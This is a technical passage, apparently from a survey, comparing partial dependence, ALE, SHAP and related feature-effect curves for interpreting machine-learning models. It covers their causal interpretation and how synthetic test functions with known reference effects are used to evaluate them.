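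This happens because a tree divides the feature space into rectangles and predicts the average training outcome in each. A rectangle that covers an empty corner must also include some training data, which may come from points where both features are high or where both are low. The prediction in the corner therefore depends on where the tree made its cuts. Neural networks failed differently, with predictions in the corners that varied widely from one trained network to the next. A linear regression avoided the problem because its PD curve is a straight line with the fitted slope, however correlated the features are. The problem arises only when the model is flexible and the features are dependent.

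PD still correctly reflects the forest's response in the corners, which matters to anyone who plans to use the forest on unusual cases. The objection is much stronger when people read the curve as a description of the world or of the model's behaviour on ordinary cases.

High accuracy on the observed data does not make a PD curve reliable. In *Model-Agnostic Effects Plots for Interpreting Machine Learning Models*, Grömping (2020) trained two random forests on 2,000 simulated points whose two features had a correlation of −0.9. Both explained 95.3% of the variance in the training data. Over a full grid of feature combinations, including the empty corners, one forest had a mean squared error of 336 and the other 133, while a correctly specified linear model had an error of 0.04. The worse forest's PD curve was almost flat, although the true curve rises steadily. The same forest's ALE curve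 rose at roughly the right rate in the middle of the range.

Hooker and Mentch, like Grömping, warn against computing PD by averaging only the parts of each ICE curve that lie near the data. The average would then cover different rows at each feature value, so it would pick up the effects of correlated features, as the conditional-mean curve does. Hooker and Mentch instead mark the supported part of each ICE curve with a solid line. Grömping proposes stratified PD, which splits the rows by a correlated feature and draws a separate PD curve for each group, over only the feature values that occur in that group. In a forest trained on 392 cars, predicted fuel economy fell steeply with engine size among the least powerful fifth of cars and hardly at all among the most powerful. Stratified PD reduces extrapolation but doesn't remove it, and the analyst has to know which feature to split on.

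### What a curve should recover

Researchers have also proposed formal criteria for a good curve. Suppose the model is f = g(X) + h(Z), where h may contain any interactions among the other features. A curve for X should then have the shape of g, whatever its height. As Zhao and Hastie note in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models* (2019), this property helped to motivate PD. Short proofs show which curves have it:

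- PD is E[g(x) + h(Z)] = g(x) + E[h(Z)], and the last term does not depend on x.
- For ALE, every row has the slope g′(x), so adding up the average slopes gives g(x) plus a constant.
- With marginal SHAP, revealing X changes the expected output by g(x) − E[g(X)], whichever other features are already known. The Shapley value averages identical changes, so it equals that difference.
- The conditional-mean curve is g(x) + E[h(Z) | X = x]. It fails whenever the last term varies with x.

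Conditional SHAP fails too. In the example with two features that are always equal, it gave half the credit to the feature that the model did not use.

That example also breaks Sundararajan and Najmi's Dummy axiom, which requires zero credit for a feature that never changes the model's output. For effect curves, the equivalent requirement is a flat line for such a feature. An unused feature is the case in which g is constant, so any curve that recovers additive terms already passes this test.

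Another criterion is that if f = g(X) × h(Z), the curve for X should be g multiplied by a constant, again ignoring height. When the features are independent, all five curves meet this criterion because they coincide. When the features are dependent, only PD meets it in general, because E[g(x)h(Z)] = g(x)E[h(Z)]. ALE can fail because it averages the slope g′(t)h(Z) among rows near t, and the average of h(Z) in those rows can change with t. PD can meet the criterion and still be uninformative. If h(Z) averages zero, the constant is zero and the curve is flat, as it is for x₁x₂ when both features are centred on zero.

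| Curve | Additive term | Product, independent features | Product, dependent features | Flat for an unused feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PD | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ALE | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| SHAP, marginal masking | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Conditional mean | No | Yes | No | No |
| SHAP, conditional masking | No | Yes | No | No |

These criteria favour curves that explain the model. The conditional-mean curve fails the additive test because it includes the contributions of correlated features, but the manager planning staff levels needs those contributions included.

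### The case for ALE and Grömping's criticism

In later versions of the paper that introduced ALE, Apley and Jingyu Zhu call the method unbiased. Grömping explains that this means ALE recovers additive terms at any correlation, and products when the features are uncorrelated. ALE also avoids extrapolation and takes little compute. Together, these properties make a strong case for ALE when a flexible model has dependent features.

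Grömping's objection concerns models with interactions. Take

f(x₁, x₂) = 200 + x₁ − 0.5x₂ + 0.1x₁x₂

where x₁ has mean 10 and standard deviation 2, and x₂ has mean 50 and standard deviation 5. The PD curve for x₂ has a slope of 0.5 at any correlation. The ALE curve depends on the correlation. At −0.9, its slope falls from 0.86 at x₂ = 40 to 0.14 at x₂ = 60. At +0.9, it rises from 0.14 to 0.86 over the same range. The model is the same in both cases.

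Apley and Zhu noticed that a feature's ALE curve can include its interaction with a correlated feature, but argued that nobody should expect a single-feature curve to exclude it. Grömping replies that the same argument would justify the conditional-mean curve, which Apley and Zhu reject. She concludes that ALE is conceptually flawed whenever correlation and interaction both matter.

The comparison goes too far, because ALE never draws an effect for a feature that the model ignores, whereas the conditional-mean curve can. But Grömping has identified a reason ALE curves are easy to misread. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.9, the ALE curve rises by 3.8 between x₁ = 0 and x₁ = 2, but if we take the rows that start at 0 and raise x₁ to 2, their predictions rise by only 2 on average. The ALE curve rises further because each step uses the rows near that value of x₁, and rows with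 higher x₁ tend to have higher x₂. An ALE curve is therefore a good guide to the effect of a small change among rows near a given value, but not to the effect of a large change on any particular group.

Grömping recommends drawing PD curves together with ICE curves and points marking the actual predictions, so that readers can see where the data end. This is good advice for a model that extrapolates sensibly, but the random forest results make it hard to accept as a general rule. Grömping concedes that ALE's flaw seemed less pronounced in the random forests, probably because they tended to miss the interaction in the corners without data.

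### What the impossibility theorems cover

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) makes a broader criticism. It covers methods that give each feature a number for a single prediction and that satisfy completeness and linearity. Completeness means that the numbers add up to the prediction minus an average or baseline prediction. Linearity means that the attribution for a sum of models is the sum of their attributions. SHAP has both properties, as does integrated gradients, a common method for neural networks. The theorems state that, if the class of possible models is rich enough, no rule based only on such attributions can guarantee better results than random guessing on certain questions about the model. One such question is whether a small increase in a feature would raise the prediction.

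For example, if the only feature, x, is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the models f(x) = x and f(x) = −x both have an average prediction of 0. Both also predict 0 at x = 0, so the attribution there is 0 for both, although one model is rising and the other is falling.

The theorems concern attributions at a single row, so they do not directly cover PD, ICE or ALE, and they do not rule out learning more from a whole SHAP curve. In the example, the two models have SHAP curves x and −x, which distinguish them. A curve can still hide how a model treats individual rows when there are interactions, but the theorems concern a different problem.

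Despite these results, an analyst can still learn about a black-box model's behaviour. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model repeatedly to answer it. For example, to learn whether raising a patient's age would raise the predicted risk, an analyst can change the age and run the model again, as an ICE curve does.

### From the model to the world

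The city planner's question about warmer days requires a causal answer. Zhao and Hastie point out that PD has the same formula as a well-known method for estimating causal effects, Judea Pearl's back-door adjustment. Write Y for the real outcome and do(X = x) for an intervention that sets X to x. Under the right conditions,

E[Y | do(X = x)] = ∫ E[Y | X = x, Z = z] dP(z)

where P is the distribution of the other features in the population. If the model f equals the true average outcome for each combination of features, then replacing E[Y | X = x, Z = z] with f(x, z) gives the PD curve.

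The conditions require that no feature in Z is an effect of X and that Z blocks every back-door path between X and Y. A back-door path is a route of causal links that begins with an arrow into X, and it usually runs through a common cause. The month, for example, affects both temperature and people's willingness to cycle, so the model should include it. Adding more features doesn't always help, because adjusting for a common effect of two variables can create a misleading association between them. *Causal Perspectives on “Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables”* (Zhao, 2024) adds that the data must contain enough overlap between values of X and values of Z. Without it, the extrapolation problem returns, because the data can't show what happens at combinations that never occur.

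Zhao notes that the program's output depends only on its inputs, so there can be no unmeasured common causes. PD therefore always has a causal meaning for the program, but it has one for the world only if the further assumptions hold.

Zhao and Hastie tried the causal reading on house prices in 506 areas around Boston. They assumed that air pollution did not cause any of the other features and that those features blocked all the back-door paths. PD curves from three kinds of model suggested that nitric oxides hardly affected prices until the concentration reached about 0.67 parts per 10 million, where prices dropped. They do not claim to know whether pollution or an unmeasured difference between areas caused the drop. They recommend using PD to suggest causal hypotheses and then testing those hypotheses in a carefully designed study.

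An accurate model can also estimate the wrong causal quantity. Zhao and Hastie describe a learning algorithm that found pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. Hospitals were sending the asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where they received better treatment. The pattern was real under that policy, but a doctor deciding whom to admit needs to know the risk without intensive care.

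PD does not give the total effect of an intervention when changing one feature would change others. *Causal Dependence Plots* (Loftus, Bynum and Hansen, 2023) presents curves for this case. The analyst supplies a causal model of the features, sets one feature to a new value, and calculates how the features that depend on it would respond in each row. The analyst then runs the prediction model on the altered rows and averages its outputs. Repeating this over a range of values gives the total dependence plot.

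Their main example has parental income P, school funding F and graduates' starting salary S, with

F = 2P³ + noise, S = F − P² + noise

Suppose the prediction model has learned the true function, F − P². The PD curve for income is −P² plus a constant, so it falls by 1 as income goes from 0 to 1. The ALE curve has the same shape. But higher income also raises school funding in this system, so the total effect is 2P³ − P², which rises by 1 over the same range. PD shows only the direct effect of income, with funding held at its observed values.

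The conditional-mean curve is also 2P³ − P² here, because average funding varies with income only through income's effect on it. The curve that failed the additive test therefore gives the correct total effect. Suppose instead that a common cause, such as district wealth, produces the same relation between income and funding, and that income has no influence on funding. Raising a family's income would then leave funding unchanged, so PD would give the correct effect and the conditional-mean curve would not. The data on income and funding could look identical in the two cases, so an analyst needs causal knowledge to choose between the curves. Which Shapley values are correct also depends on the causal structure. In a linear example in *Causal Shapley Values* (2020), the causally correct values equal the marginal ones when two features share a common cause, and the conditional ones when the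 features influence each other.

In slides on causal dependence plots, Loftus distinguishes how a model uses a feature from how it depends on that feature. The dependence matters for indirect discrimination, where a protected characteristic affects a decision through other inputs. A model that never uses the characteristic has a flat PD curve for it, but the total dependence plot can still slope steeply.

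Even with a correct causal diagram, a curve can be wrong about the true effect because the model may not have learned it. When Loftus and colleagues trained a random forest on the salary data, the curve for its direct dependence on income rose, although the true direct effect falls. Income and funding were so closely related that the forest could predict salaries well without separating their effects correctly.

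The diagram may be wrong too, so Loftus and colleagues draw the curves for several candidate diagrams, for example with and without a link from income to school funding, and show the range between them. They argue that needing a causal model adds little burden, since PD already relies on background data that may not match the population of interest. This understates the difficulty, because in the salary example a single arrow determines whether the predicted salary rises or falls with income.

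## How synthetic functions supply a known answer

Loftus and colleagues wrote the salary formula themselves, so they could tell that their random forest misrepresented the direct effect of income. Most tests of feature-effect methods work the same way. A researcher invents a function and some data, works out the curve that a method should return (the reference effect), and measures how far the method's output is from that curve.

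### Building a testbed

A testbed takes five steps:

1. Choose a function f of a few features.
2. Choose a joint distribution for the features, including any dependence between them, and generate rows from it.
3. Derive the reference effect, either on paper or by averaging over a very large sample.
4. Apply the methods to f itself, or to a model trained on outcomes that f generates, usually with noise added.
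5. Centre both curves and measure the gap between them, for example as a mean squared error.

Heiß and colleagues built three testbeds like this. One uses x₁ + x₂²/2 + x₁x₂ with a correlation of 0.9, the function behind the five exact curves worked out earlier, and adds two features that have no effect. They trained spline models and boosted trees on 1,250 or 10,000 noisy rows and repeated this 30 times with new data. For the reference effect, they ran PD or ALE on the function itself with 10,000 fresh rows. They used the same intervals as for the trained model, so interval placement could not cause a difference between the two effects.

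What a testbed tests depends on where the two curves come from.

| Method applied to | Reference effect from | Possible causes of a gap |
|---|---|---|
| The function | The function | Too few rows, badly placed intervals |
| A trained model | The same model, with many more rows | The same causes, on a rougher surface |
| A trained model | The function | All of these, plus anything the model learned wrongly |

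Heiß and colleagues also ran the version in the first row, with sample sizes from ten to a million and no model involved.

The version in the second row doesn't need an invented function, because the trained model can serve as the known function. In *RHALE*, Gkolemis, Dalamagas and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network on Californian house prices and computed ALE curves from all 15,639 training rows with 80 intervals. They treated these curves as correct and checked how well random samples of 1,000 rows reproduced them. This test uses real data and has a known answer, but it only measures how accurately ALE is estimated, not whether ALE was the right curve to draw or whether the network modelled the housing market accurately.

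The version in the third row is the most common and the hardest to interpret, because a large gap may come from errors in the model rather than the explanation. For example, a PD curve that includes a random forest's bad predictions in a region without data would be close to a reference computed from the forest but far from one computed from the function.

### Three kinds of reference effect

The simplest reference effect is the feature's own term in an additive function. If f = g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂), the reference for x₁ is g₁. PD, ALE and marginal SHAP all target g₁, however correlated the features are, so it is a fair reference for all three. Chang and Chang (2025) use this reference in *Accelerated Aggregated D-Optimal Designs for Estimating Main Effects in Black-Box Models* to test their method, A2D2E, which replaces ALE's differences with slopes from small linear fits around each row. They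 include the conditional-mean curve only for comparison, because its target is not g₁ when the features are dependent.

The drawback of additive functions is that they have no interactions, and PD, ALE and marginal SHAP have different targets only when features interact. With an interaction, a feature no longer has a term that is clearly its effect. For example, the RHALE paper uses the test function 4x₁² + x₂² + x₁x₂, where x₁ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and x₂ is normally distributed around x₁. Gkolemis and colleagues give the effect of x₁ as 4x₁², which leaves out the product x₁x₂. The model's slope in x₁ is 8x₁ + x₂, which averages 9x₁ among rows with a given x₁, so the exact ALE curve is 4.5x₁². The exact PD curve is 4x₁² + 0.5x₁. This mistake did not affect their error scores, because they calculated those against an ALE curve from a million simulated rows.

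The second kind is **each method's own population curve**, which Heiß and colleagues use. They compare estimated PD with exact PD and estimated ALE with exact ALE, so the test doesn't penalize a method for having a different target. But it also doesn't show whether the target is worth estimating. For example, a method that drew a flat line for every feature of every model would have no error against its own target.

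The third kind is **an integrated derivative**. The researcher takes the function's slope in x₁, averages it over the other features, and adds up the averages as x₁ increases. The result depends on which rows the researcher averages over, so this definition of an effect is less neutral than it looks. In the example x₁ + x₂²/2 + x₁x₂, averaging over all rows gives the PD curve, and averaging over the rows near each value of x₁ gives the ALE curve.

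Chang and Chang use both versions. When they vary the number of intervals, they average the slope over nearby rows to get the reference. For a set of functions with interactions, they average the slope as if all the features were independent, which gives the PD curve for an independent population. They acknowledge that this comparison is unfair when the data are correlated. One of these functions is x₁x₂ − x₂x₃ + x₄x₁, with every feature between 0 and 1. The reference for x₁ is a straight line, but if the four features are nearly equal, the exact ALE curve is close to x₁². Even a perfect ALE estimate would then have an error of about 0.04 on their measure, averaged over the four features.

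Derivatives also miss jumps. The RHALE paper opens with a function whose slope in x₂ is −5 when x₃ is negative and +5 when it is positive. The derivative with respect to x₃ is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it does not exist. Gkolemis and colleagues conclude that x₃ is unrelated to the output because its curve is flat and does not vary between rows. But x₃ does affect the output. In a row with x₂ = 1, moving x₃ from just below zero to just above it raises the output by 10. The average curve is correctly flat only because the jumps cancel over positive and negative x₂. A reference made of derivatives is therefore unreliable for tree models, whose predictions change only in jumps.

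### When the reference decides the winner

If a researcher defines the true effect by adding up average slopes near the data, then no matter how much data there is, ALE is correct by definition and PD is wrong whenever its target differs from ALE's.

Several papers that favour ALE argue this way. Gkolemis and colleagues called ALE correct for their function with x₂ always equal to x₁ after reading the effect of x₁ off its slope along the data. The RHALE paper does the same with the function discussed below. The calculations are right and illustrate well how the curves differ, but they can't be evidence that ALE is the better method, because the choice of reference had already determined which method would be judged correct.

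Comparing methods that estimate the same quantity avoids this problem. RHALE, which chooses the widths of ALE's intervals automatically, can be tested fairly against ALE with fixed intervals because both estimate the same curve. To compare PD with ALE, a researcher needs an additive function or a question whose correct answer doesn't depend on how either method defines an effect. The simulated drug response described earlier allowed the second kind of test, because the correct answer was the list of genes that Chen and colleagues had used to generate the response.

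The choice of function can also favour a method, even when the reference is fair. Gkolemis and colleagues tested their ALE estimator on a function that equals x₁x₂ close to the line x₂ = x₁ and diverges rapidly elsewhere, with all the data on the line. Chang and Chang use a similar function, with a quadratic penalty, multiplied by 7, when x₁ and x₂ are more than 1.2 apart. These functions show that extrapolation can do damage, but the researcher chooses how much. Replacing 7 with 14 would double the penalty's contribution to the PD curve but provide no more evidence about real models.

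### One function, several correct answers

The tutorial Effector's *Global Effect* compares methods on a function from the RHALE paper:

f = sin(2πx₁)(1[x₁ < 0] − 2·1[x₃ < 0]) + x₁x₂ + x₂

Here 1[x₁ < 0] equals 1 when x₁ is negative and 0 otherwise. Five sixths of the x₁ values are spread evenly between −0.5 and 0, and the rest between 0 and 0.5. The feature x₂ is independent of the others, with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and x₃ is x₁ plus a tiny amount of noise. The curves below leave out this noise, so x₁ and x₃ have the same sign.

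**PD.** Averaged over all rows, x₂ is 0 and 1[x₃ < 0] is 5/6. The curve is therefore sin(2πx₁)(1[x₁ < 0] − 5/3).

**ALE** averages the slope over rows near each x₁. In those rows, the bracket is 1 − 2 = −1 when x₁ is below zero and 0 when it is above. The average slope is therefore −2π cos(2πx₁) below zero and 0 above, which integrates to −sin(2πx₁)·1[x₁ < 0].

The conditional-mean curve is the same as ALE in this case. A change in x₃ matters only when x₃ crosses zero, where x₁ is also near zero, so sin(2πx₁) is almost zero. We therefore can't use this function to distinguish ALE from the conditional-mean curve, which ALE was designed to replace.

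**SHAP with marginal masking.** The Shapley values for a sum are the sums of the Shapley values for its terms, so we can treat each term separately. The calculation requires the average of sin(2πx₁), which is −4/(3π), and the average of sin(2πx₁)·1[x₁ < 0], which is −5/(3π).

- The term sin(2πx₁)·1[x₁ < 0] involves only x₁, so x₁ receives its value minus its average, sin(2πx₁)·1[x₁ < 0] + 5/(3π).
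- For −2 sin(2πx₁)·1[x₃ < 0], revealing x₁ before x₃ changes the expected output from 10/(3π) to −(5/3) sin(2πx₁). Revealing x₁ after a negative x₃ changes it from 8/(3π) to −2 sin(2πx₁). After a positive x₃, it changes nothing. The credit for x₁ is the average over the two orders, −(5/6) sin(2πx₁) − 5/(3π) − (sin(2πx₁) + 4/(3π))·1[x₃ < 0].
- The product x₁x₂ contributes nothing on average, because x₂ averages zero at every value of x₁. The last term does not involve x₁.

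Since x₁ and x₃ have the same sign, most of this cancels, leaving

SHAP(x₁) = −(5/6) sin(2πx₁) − (4/(3π))·1[x₁ < 0]

The second part is a step that lowers the curve by 4/(3π), or about 0.42, everywhere below zero. Effector omits this step and gives the SHAP curve as −(5/6) sin(2πx₁). The step is needed because, when a model's interactions involve only pairs of features, as here, each feature's marginal Shapley values must average zero over the population. Without the step, they average 0.35. Centring can't correct the printed curve, because it shifts every point by the same amount and the step applies only below zero.

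**SHAP with conditional masking** splits the credit equally between x₁ and x₃ because knowing either one reveals the other, so its curve for x₁ is half the ALE curve.

| Curve for x₁, centred over the population | x₁ = −0.25 | x₁ = 0.25 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| PD | 0.49 | −1.84 | −2.33 |
| ALE and conditional mean | 0.47 | −0.53 | −1.00 |
| SHAP, marginal masking | 0.41 | −0.83 | −1.24 |
| SHAP, conditional masking | 0.23 | −0.27 | −0.50 |
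| SHAP as printed in the tutorial | 0.48 | −1.19 | −1.67 |

The first four rows are correct answers to different questions, but the last row isn't the answer to any of them. If someone used that last row as a reference, flawless SHAP software would have a root-mean-square error of 0.16, however many rows of data it used.

The code adds a smaller discrepancy by drawing 150 rows below zero and 20 at or above it, which puts 88% of the rows on the left instead of 83%. PD computed from those rows has a coefficient near 1.76, while the formula has 5/3. Neither problem would mislead anyone badly in a tutorial, but both show that a synthetic function supplies a known answer only if someone has derived it correctly. With three features, there are only eight sets of features to evaluate, so a researcher can easily check a hand-derived SHAP curve by brute force on a large sample.

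### Changing interaction and dependence separately

A single function gives a result for one combination of interaction and dependence. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, use a generator with a separate setting for each. The eight features are standard normal, and every pair has the same correlation ρ. The function mixes two parts:

f = κ(√(1 − τ)·A + √τ·H)

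The additive part, A, has linear, sine, squared and S-shaped terms. The interaction part, H, is x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + 0.8x₅x₆. Both parts are scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, and the constant κ sets the standard deviation of f to 2.5. The interaction weight τ first varies from 0 to 0.75 while ρ stays at 0. Then τ is held at 0.2 while ρ takes the values 0.3, 0.6 and 0.85.

When ρ is zero, τ is exactly the share of the variance of f that comes from H. The expected value of a product such as x₁x₂ is still zero when any one feature is known, so H is uncorrelated with every additive function. The variances of the two parts therefore add up, and the additive part accounts for the remaining 1 − τ. At τ = 0.25, no sum of single-feature curves can reproduce more than 75% of the variance of f.

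This breaks down when the features are correlated, as Selbæk and Hammer point out. The average of x₁x₂ among rows with a given x₁ is then ρx₁², which is a function of x₁ alone. The best additive approximation to the product is a constant plus ρ/(1 + ρ²) times x₁² + x₂², and it accounts for this share of the product's variance:

4ρ²/(1 + ρ²)²

That is 30% at ρ = 0.3, 78% at 0.6 and 97% at 0.85. The percentage rises with ρ because when x₁ and x₂ are nearly equal, x₁x₂ is nearly x₁², which a curve in x₁ alone can represent.

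The correlation sweep therefore changes both the dependence between features and the share of variance that an additive explanation can capture. At τ = 0.2, interactions that no additive explanation can capture make up 20% of the variance when ρ is zero, but less than 1% when ρ is 0.85. If a method does better at the higher correlation, the function may just have been easier to explain. To change only the dependence, a researcher would have to raise τ along with ρ so that the additive share stayed constant. This would work only within limits, because at ρ = 0.85 even a function made entirely of H is almost additive.

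Selbæk and Hammer also left out datasets in which more than 60% of the columns have only two values. The curve for such a column consists of two points, so it has no shape for a method to estimate.

### References from interventions on the model

A reference can also come from the trained model instead of the formula. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, argue that an explanation should describe what the model does, even if the model has learned something false. They therefore change the input, run the model again and record how the output changes.

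The idea comes from a test with artificial pictures of birds, in which the intervention removes a part such as a wing or the beak. The training set already includes birds with missing parts, so the altered pictures are not strange to the model. For tables, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues give each feature evenly spaced levels between 0 and 1 and lower one feature by one level. The importance of feature j in a row is

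gⱼ = f(x) − f(x with feature j one level lower)

In the experiment, a neural network with three input features learned to predict whether a weighted sum of sines exceeds 0.6. With steps of 0.01, the reference gⱼ is roughly the network's slope multiplied by 0.01. The plain gradient is that slope, so it scored 0.98 out of 1 for similarity to the reference. The SHAP variant scored 0.60, but it measures credit relative to an input of zero, which is a much larger change than one level. The gradient scored higher largely because the reference was almost a gradient, which is the same circularity as with ALE. The ranking could have been different if the intervention had set a feature to zero.

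The framework deals with single predictions, but the differences can be built into curves. Averaging the differences at each level over all rows and then summing the averages gives PD. Averaging over only the rows at that level before summing gives ALE. The two agree if all combinations of levels are equally common. Interventions always produce valid inputs because the framework allows every combination of levels. It therefore avoids extrapolation by excluding the dependence between features that causes it in real tables.

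### From test functions to real data

Some researchers take their functions from physics to make the tests more realistic. Heiß and colleagues use a formula for two interfering waves:

f = √(x₁² + x₂² + 2x₁x₂ cos(θ₁ − θ₂))

The inputs are the waves' amplitudes, x₁ and x₂, and their phases, θ₁ and θ₂. The output is the amplitude of the combined wave. The formula is real, but the data are not especially lifelike because all the inputs are independent. Because of this independence, the difference θ₁ − θ₂ is spread evenly around the circle whatever the value of θ₁, so the exact effect curve for θ₁ is flat under every method. A method therefore passes this part of the test by drawing a flat line for θ₁, even though the phases matter a great deal, since they determine whether two equal waves double or cancel out.

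Failure on a test function is usually more informative than success. If an estimator misses its own target on a smooth function of two features with thousands of rows, it has a defect that is unlikely to disappear with forty columns and a jagged model. Success shows only that the method works under the test's conditions, which in the studies above are typically two to eight numerical features, a simple pattern of correlation and a short formula. Heiß and colleagues list the small number of features and the use of only two types of model among their limitations, and Miró-Nicolau and colleagues describe synthetic tests as a complement to evaluation in real applications.

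The ranking of methods can change when features are dependent. In Selbæk and Hammer's study, SHAP performed slightly worse than PD on independent features, as their theory predicts, but better on real datasets with dependent features. Anyone who had tested only the independent designs would have picked the wrong method for the real datasets, at least by that study's measure.

A better approach is to keep the real table of features, with its correlations and gaps, and replace only the outcome with one from a known function, as Chen and colleagues did with the leukaemia data. The analyst then trains the same type of model on the new outcome and checks how well PD or ALE recovers its target with that table and number of rows. The analyst still has to guess what the real function is like, especially its interactions. Trying several functions, from purely additive to strongly interacting, shows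 how much the result depends on that guess.

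## What tests against known effects have found

Some researchers test on thousands of randomly generated functions, because a single hand-picked function may happen to suit one method. Carmichael and Scheirer generated 2,000 formulas for *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers* (2021), and their *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* (2023) describes the same experiments more fully.

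### Two thousand random formulas

Each formula was a sum of terms built from operations such as products, logarithms and square roots. It had between 2 and 1,024 features, up to 95% of which had no effect, and some terms combined two or three features. The features were independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1. The methods explained the formulas directly, so there was no trained model to introduce errors.

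The comparison covered PD and four methods for explaining single predictions. Two were versions of SHAP, one with marginal masking and one, from the shapr package, with conditional masking. The other two, LIME and MAPLE, fit linear models. LIME fits its model to the black box's predictions at random points around the row being explained. MAPLE fits its model to real rows, giving more weight to those that a random forest treats as similar to the row being explained. Each method gives every feature a contribution in every row. For PD, the contribution is the height of the curve at the row's feature value.

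Carmichael and Scheirer used the values of the formula's terms as the reference. A term such as x₂x₃ belongs to two features at once, so they wrote a procedure called MatchEffects to decide what to compare:

1. Link each term to every contribution that shares a feature with it.
2. Put terms and contributions in the same group if a chain of links connects them.
3. Within each group, compare the sum of the terms with the sum of the contributions.

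For x₁ + x₂x₃ + x₃², MatchEffects compares the contribution of x₁ with the term x₁. It adds the contributions of x₂ and x₃ and compares the total with x₂x₃ + x₃². If the terms share so many features that they form a single group, any explanation that adds up to the prediction gets a perfect score, however badly it divides that total among the features. Carmichael and Scheirer therefore also measured how much the features in the matched terms and contributions overlapped.

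Error was measured in two ways. Euclidean distance is the size of the gap between the true and explained contributions, while cosine distance compares only their direction, from 0 for the same direction to 2 for the opposite one. Errors generally grew with the number of features, the number of interactions and the number of features in each interaction. SHAP with marginal masking had the smallest errors on both measures. Whether LIME or MAPLE had smaller errors depended on the measure.

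These averages include only the formulas that a method explained. SHAP explained 91% of them, PD 82%, MAPLE 80%, shapr 40% and LIME 39%. PD, LIME and SHAP usually failed because they evaluated a formula at inputs where it is undefined, such as the logarithm of a negative number. MAPLE and shapr ran out of time or memory.

A method can look better than it is if it fails to explain the harder formulas, because its average error then leaves them out. LIME seemed to improve as the number of features grew, but Carmichael and Scheirer found that it was succeeding only on the simpler of the large formulas. Suppose two methods would each have an error of 0.2 on simple formulas and 0.6 on complicated ones, and there are equally many of each. If one method explains them all, its error averages 0.4. If the other fails on every complicated formula, its error averages 0.2. Comparing methods only on formulas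 that they all explained would remove this distortion, but it would also remove many of the hard cases.

The reference also favours SHAP. With marginal masking, the Shapley values in each MatchEffects group add up to the group's terms minus their average, because the groups have no features in common. Carmichael and Scheirer add that average back before comparing, so exact Shapley values would score perfectly on any formula with a finite average, even one with many interactions. SHAP's errors therefore come from approximations, such as replacing the data with 100 representative points. PD can't score perfectly when there are interactions. For example, both PD curves are flat for the term x₂x₃.

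One reported example of a SHAP failure is the formula x₁ + e^x₄ + log(x₁x₄) + x₄/x₁, where the error grows rapidly as a feature approaches zero. If x₁ and x₄ are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average of x₄/x₁ is infinite, so there is no finite average prediction for SHAP to subtract. The failure is therefore probably due more to the formula than to SHAP.

PD may also have ranked low because its curves were at the wrong height. A raw PD curve includes the average contribution of all the other features. For example, if three additive terms have averages of 1, 2 and 3, the three raw curves add up to the prediction plus 12. The two papers describe a correction for the height of SHAP values but none for PD. An uncorrected height could explain why, for an additive model of Boston house prices, PD had a cosine distance of 0.340 and SHAP 0.001. Nearly all the matches for that model were exact,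 and without interactions the two methods estimate the same curve apart from its height. Carmichael and Scheirer also noticed that some explained curves had the right shape at the wrong height. PD's low ranking is therefore poor evidence that its curves have the wrong shape.

### Estimating ALE without moving the rows

Ordinary ALE moves rows to the edges of their intervals, which can be far from the data if the intervals are wide. DALE, an estimator of the same curve by Gkolemis and colleagues, leaves the rows where they are and uses the model's slope at each one:

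DALE(x) = Δ × Σₖ (average of ∂f/∂x over the rows in interval k)

Here Δ is the width of an interval, and the sum runs up to the interval that contains x. DALE needs a model with usable slopes, such as a neural network. It is fast because software can compute the slopes for all features in one pass. For a bike-hire model with 11 features, DALE took 1.4 seconds and ALE took 10.9 seconds.

Gkolemis and colleagues compared ALE and DALE on another function that diverges away from the data. They queried the function directly and measured each estimate's mean squared error against the exact ALE curve. They divided this error by the curve's variance, so a flat line at the right height would score 1. ALE scored 100 with one interval, 5.0 with three, 0.78 with five and 0.39 with 40. DALE scored 0.1 or less with few intervals. With 50 intervals, the two estimates were nearly the same and both inaccurate,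 because each interval had too few rows to average out the noise.

For the real bike data, the reference was an estimate with 200 intervals. On the curve for the hour of the day, ALE's error rose from 0.04 with 100 intervals to 0.79 with 25, while DALE's rose from 0.007 to 0.03. This is weaker evidence for DALE than it looks, because the hour takes only 24 values and at least 176 of the 200 intervals were therefore empty. The network also saw only whole hours in training, so its slope at 8:00 may not match the change in its predictions between 8:00 and 9:00. With 25 intervals, ALE measures changes over nearly a full hour, which is arguably closer to what a user wants to know.

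### A2D2E and the choice of query points

A2D2E, by Chang and Chang, estimates the same effect as ALE but doesn't require a differentiable model. They treat drawing an effect curve as a problem of choosing where to query the model. PD and ALE both add up average slopes, and they estimate each row's slope from only two queries, one at each edge of an interval. A2D2E uses the same rows as ALE but queries more points around each one.

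The points are the corners of a small hypercube centred on the row, with sides of length δ. A hypercube is a square for two features and a cube for three. With p features it has 2ᵖ corners, at x + (δ/2)s, where s contains +1 or −1 for each feature. The slope for feature d is

β = [1 / (2ᵖ⁻¹δ)] × Σ s_d f(x + (δ/2)s), summed over all the corners

This is the difference between the average prediction at the corners where feature d is high and the average where it is low, divided by δ. For the earlier model x₁ + x₂²/2 + x₁x₂ at the row (1, 1), with δ = 0.2, the predictions are 2.915 and 2.495 at the corners where x₁ = 1.1, and 2.495 and 2.115 where x₁ = 0.9. The averages are 2.705 and 2.305, so the slope is 0.4/0.2 = 2, which is exactly 1 + x₂.

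The corners come from the statistical theory of experimental design. For a linear function measured with random errors, they are D-optimal, which means that no other points within the cube give less overall uncertainty about the coefficients. A black-box model usually returns the same output for the same input, so it has no random errors to reduce. The corners are useful here because averaging over them smooths out jumps in the predictions.

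Chang and Chang prove that the A2D2E curve approaches the exact ALE curve as the intervals and hypercubes shrink. It approaches the true function's ALE curve only if the model's largest error also shrinks faster than δ as the amount of data grows. This is hard to achieve when features are correlated, because the model must be accurate wherever the method might query it, including places with little data.

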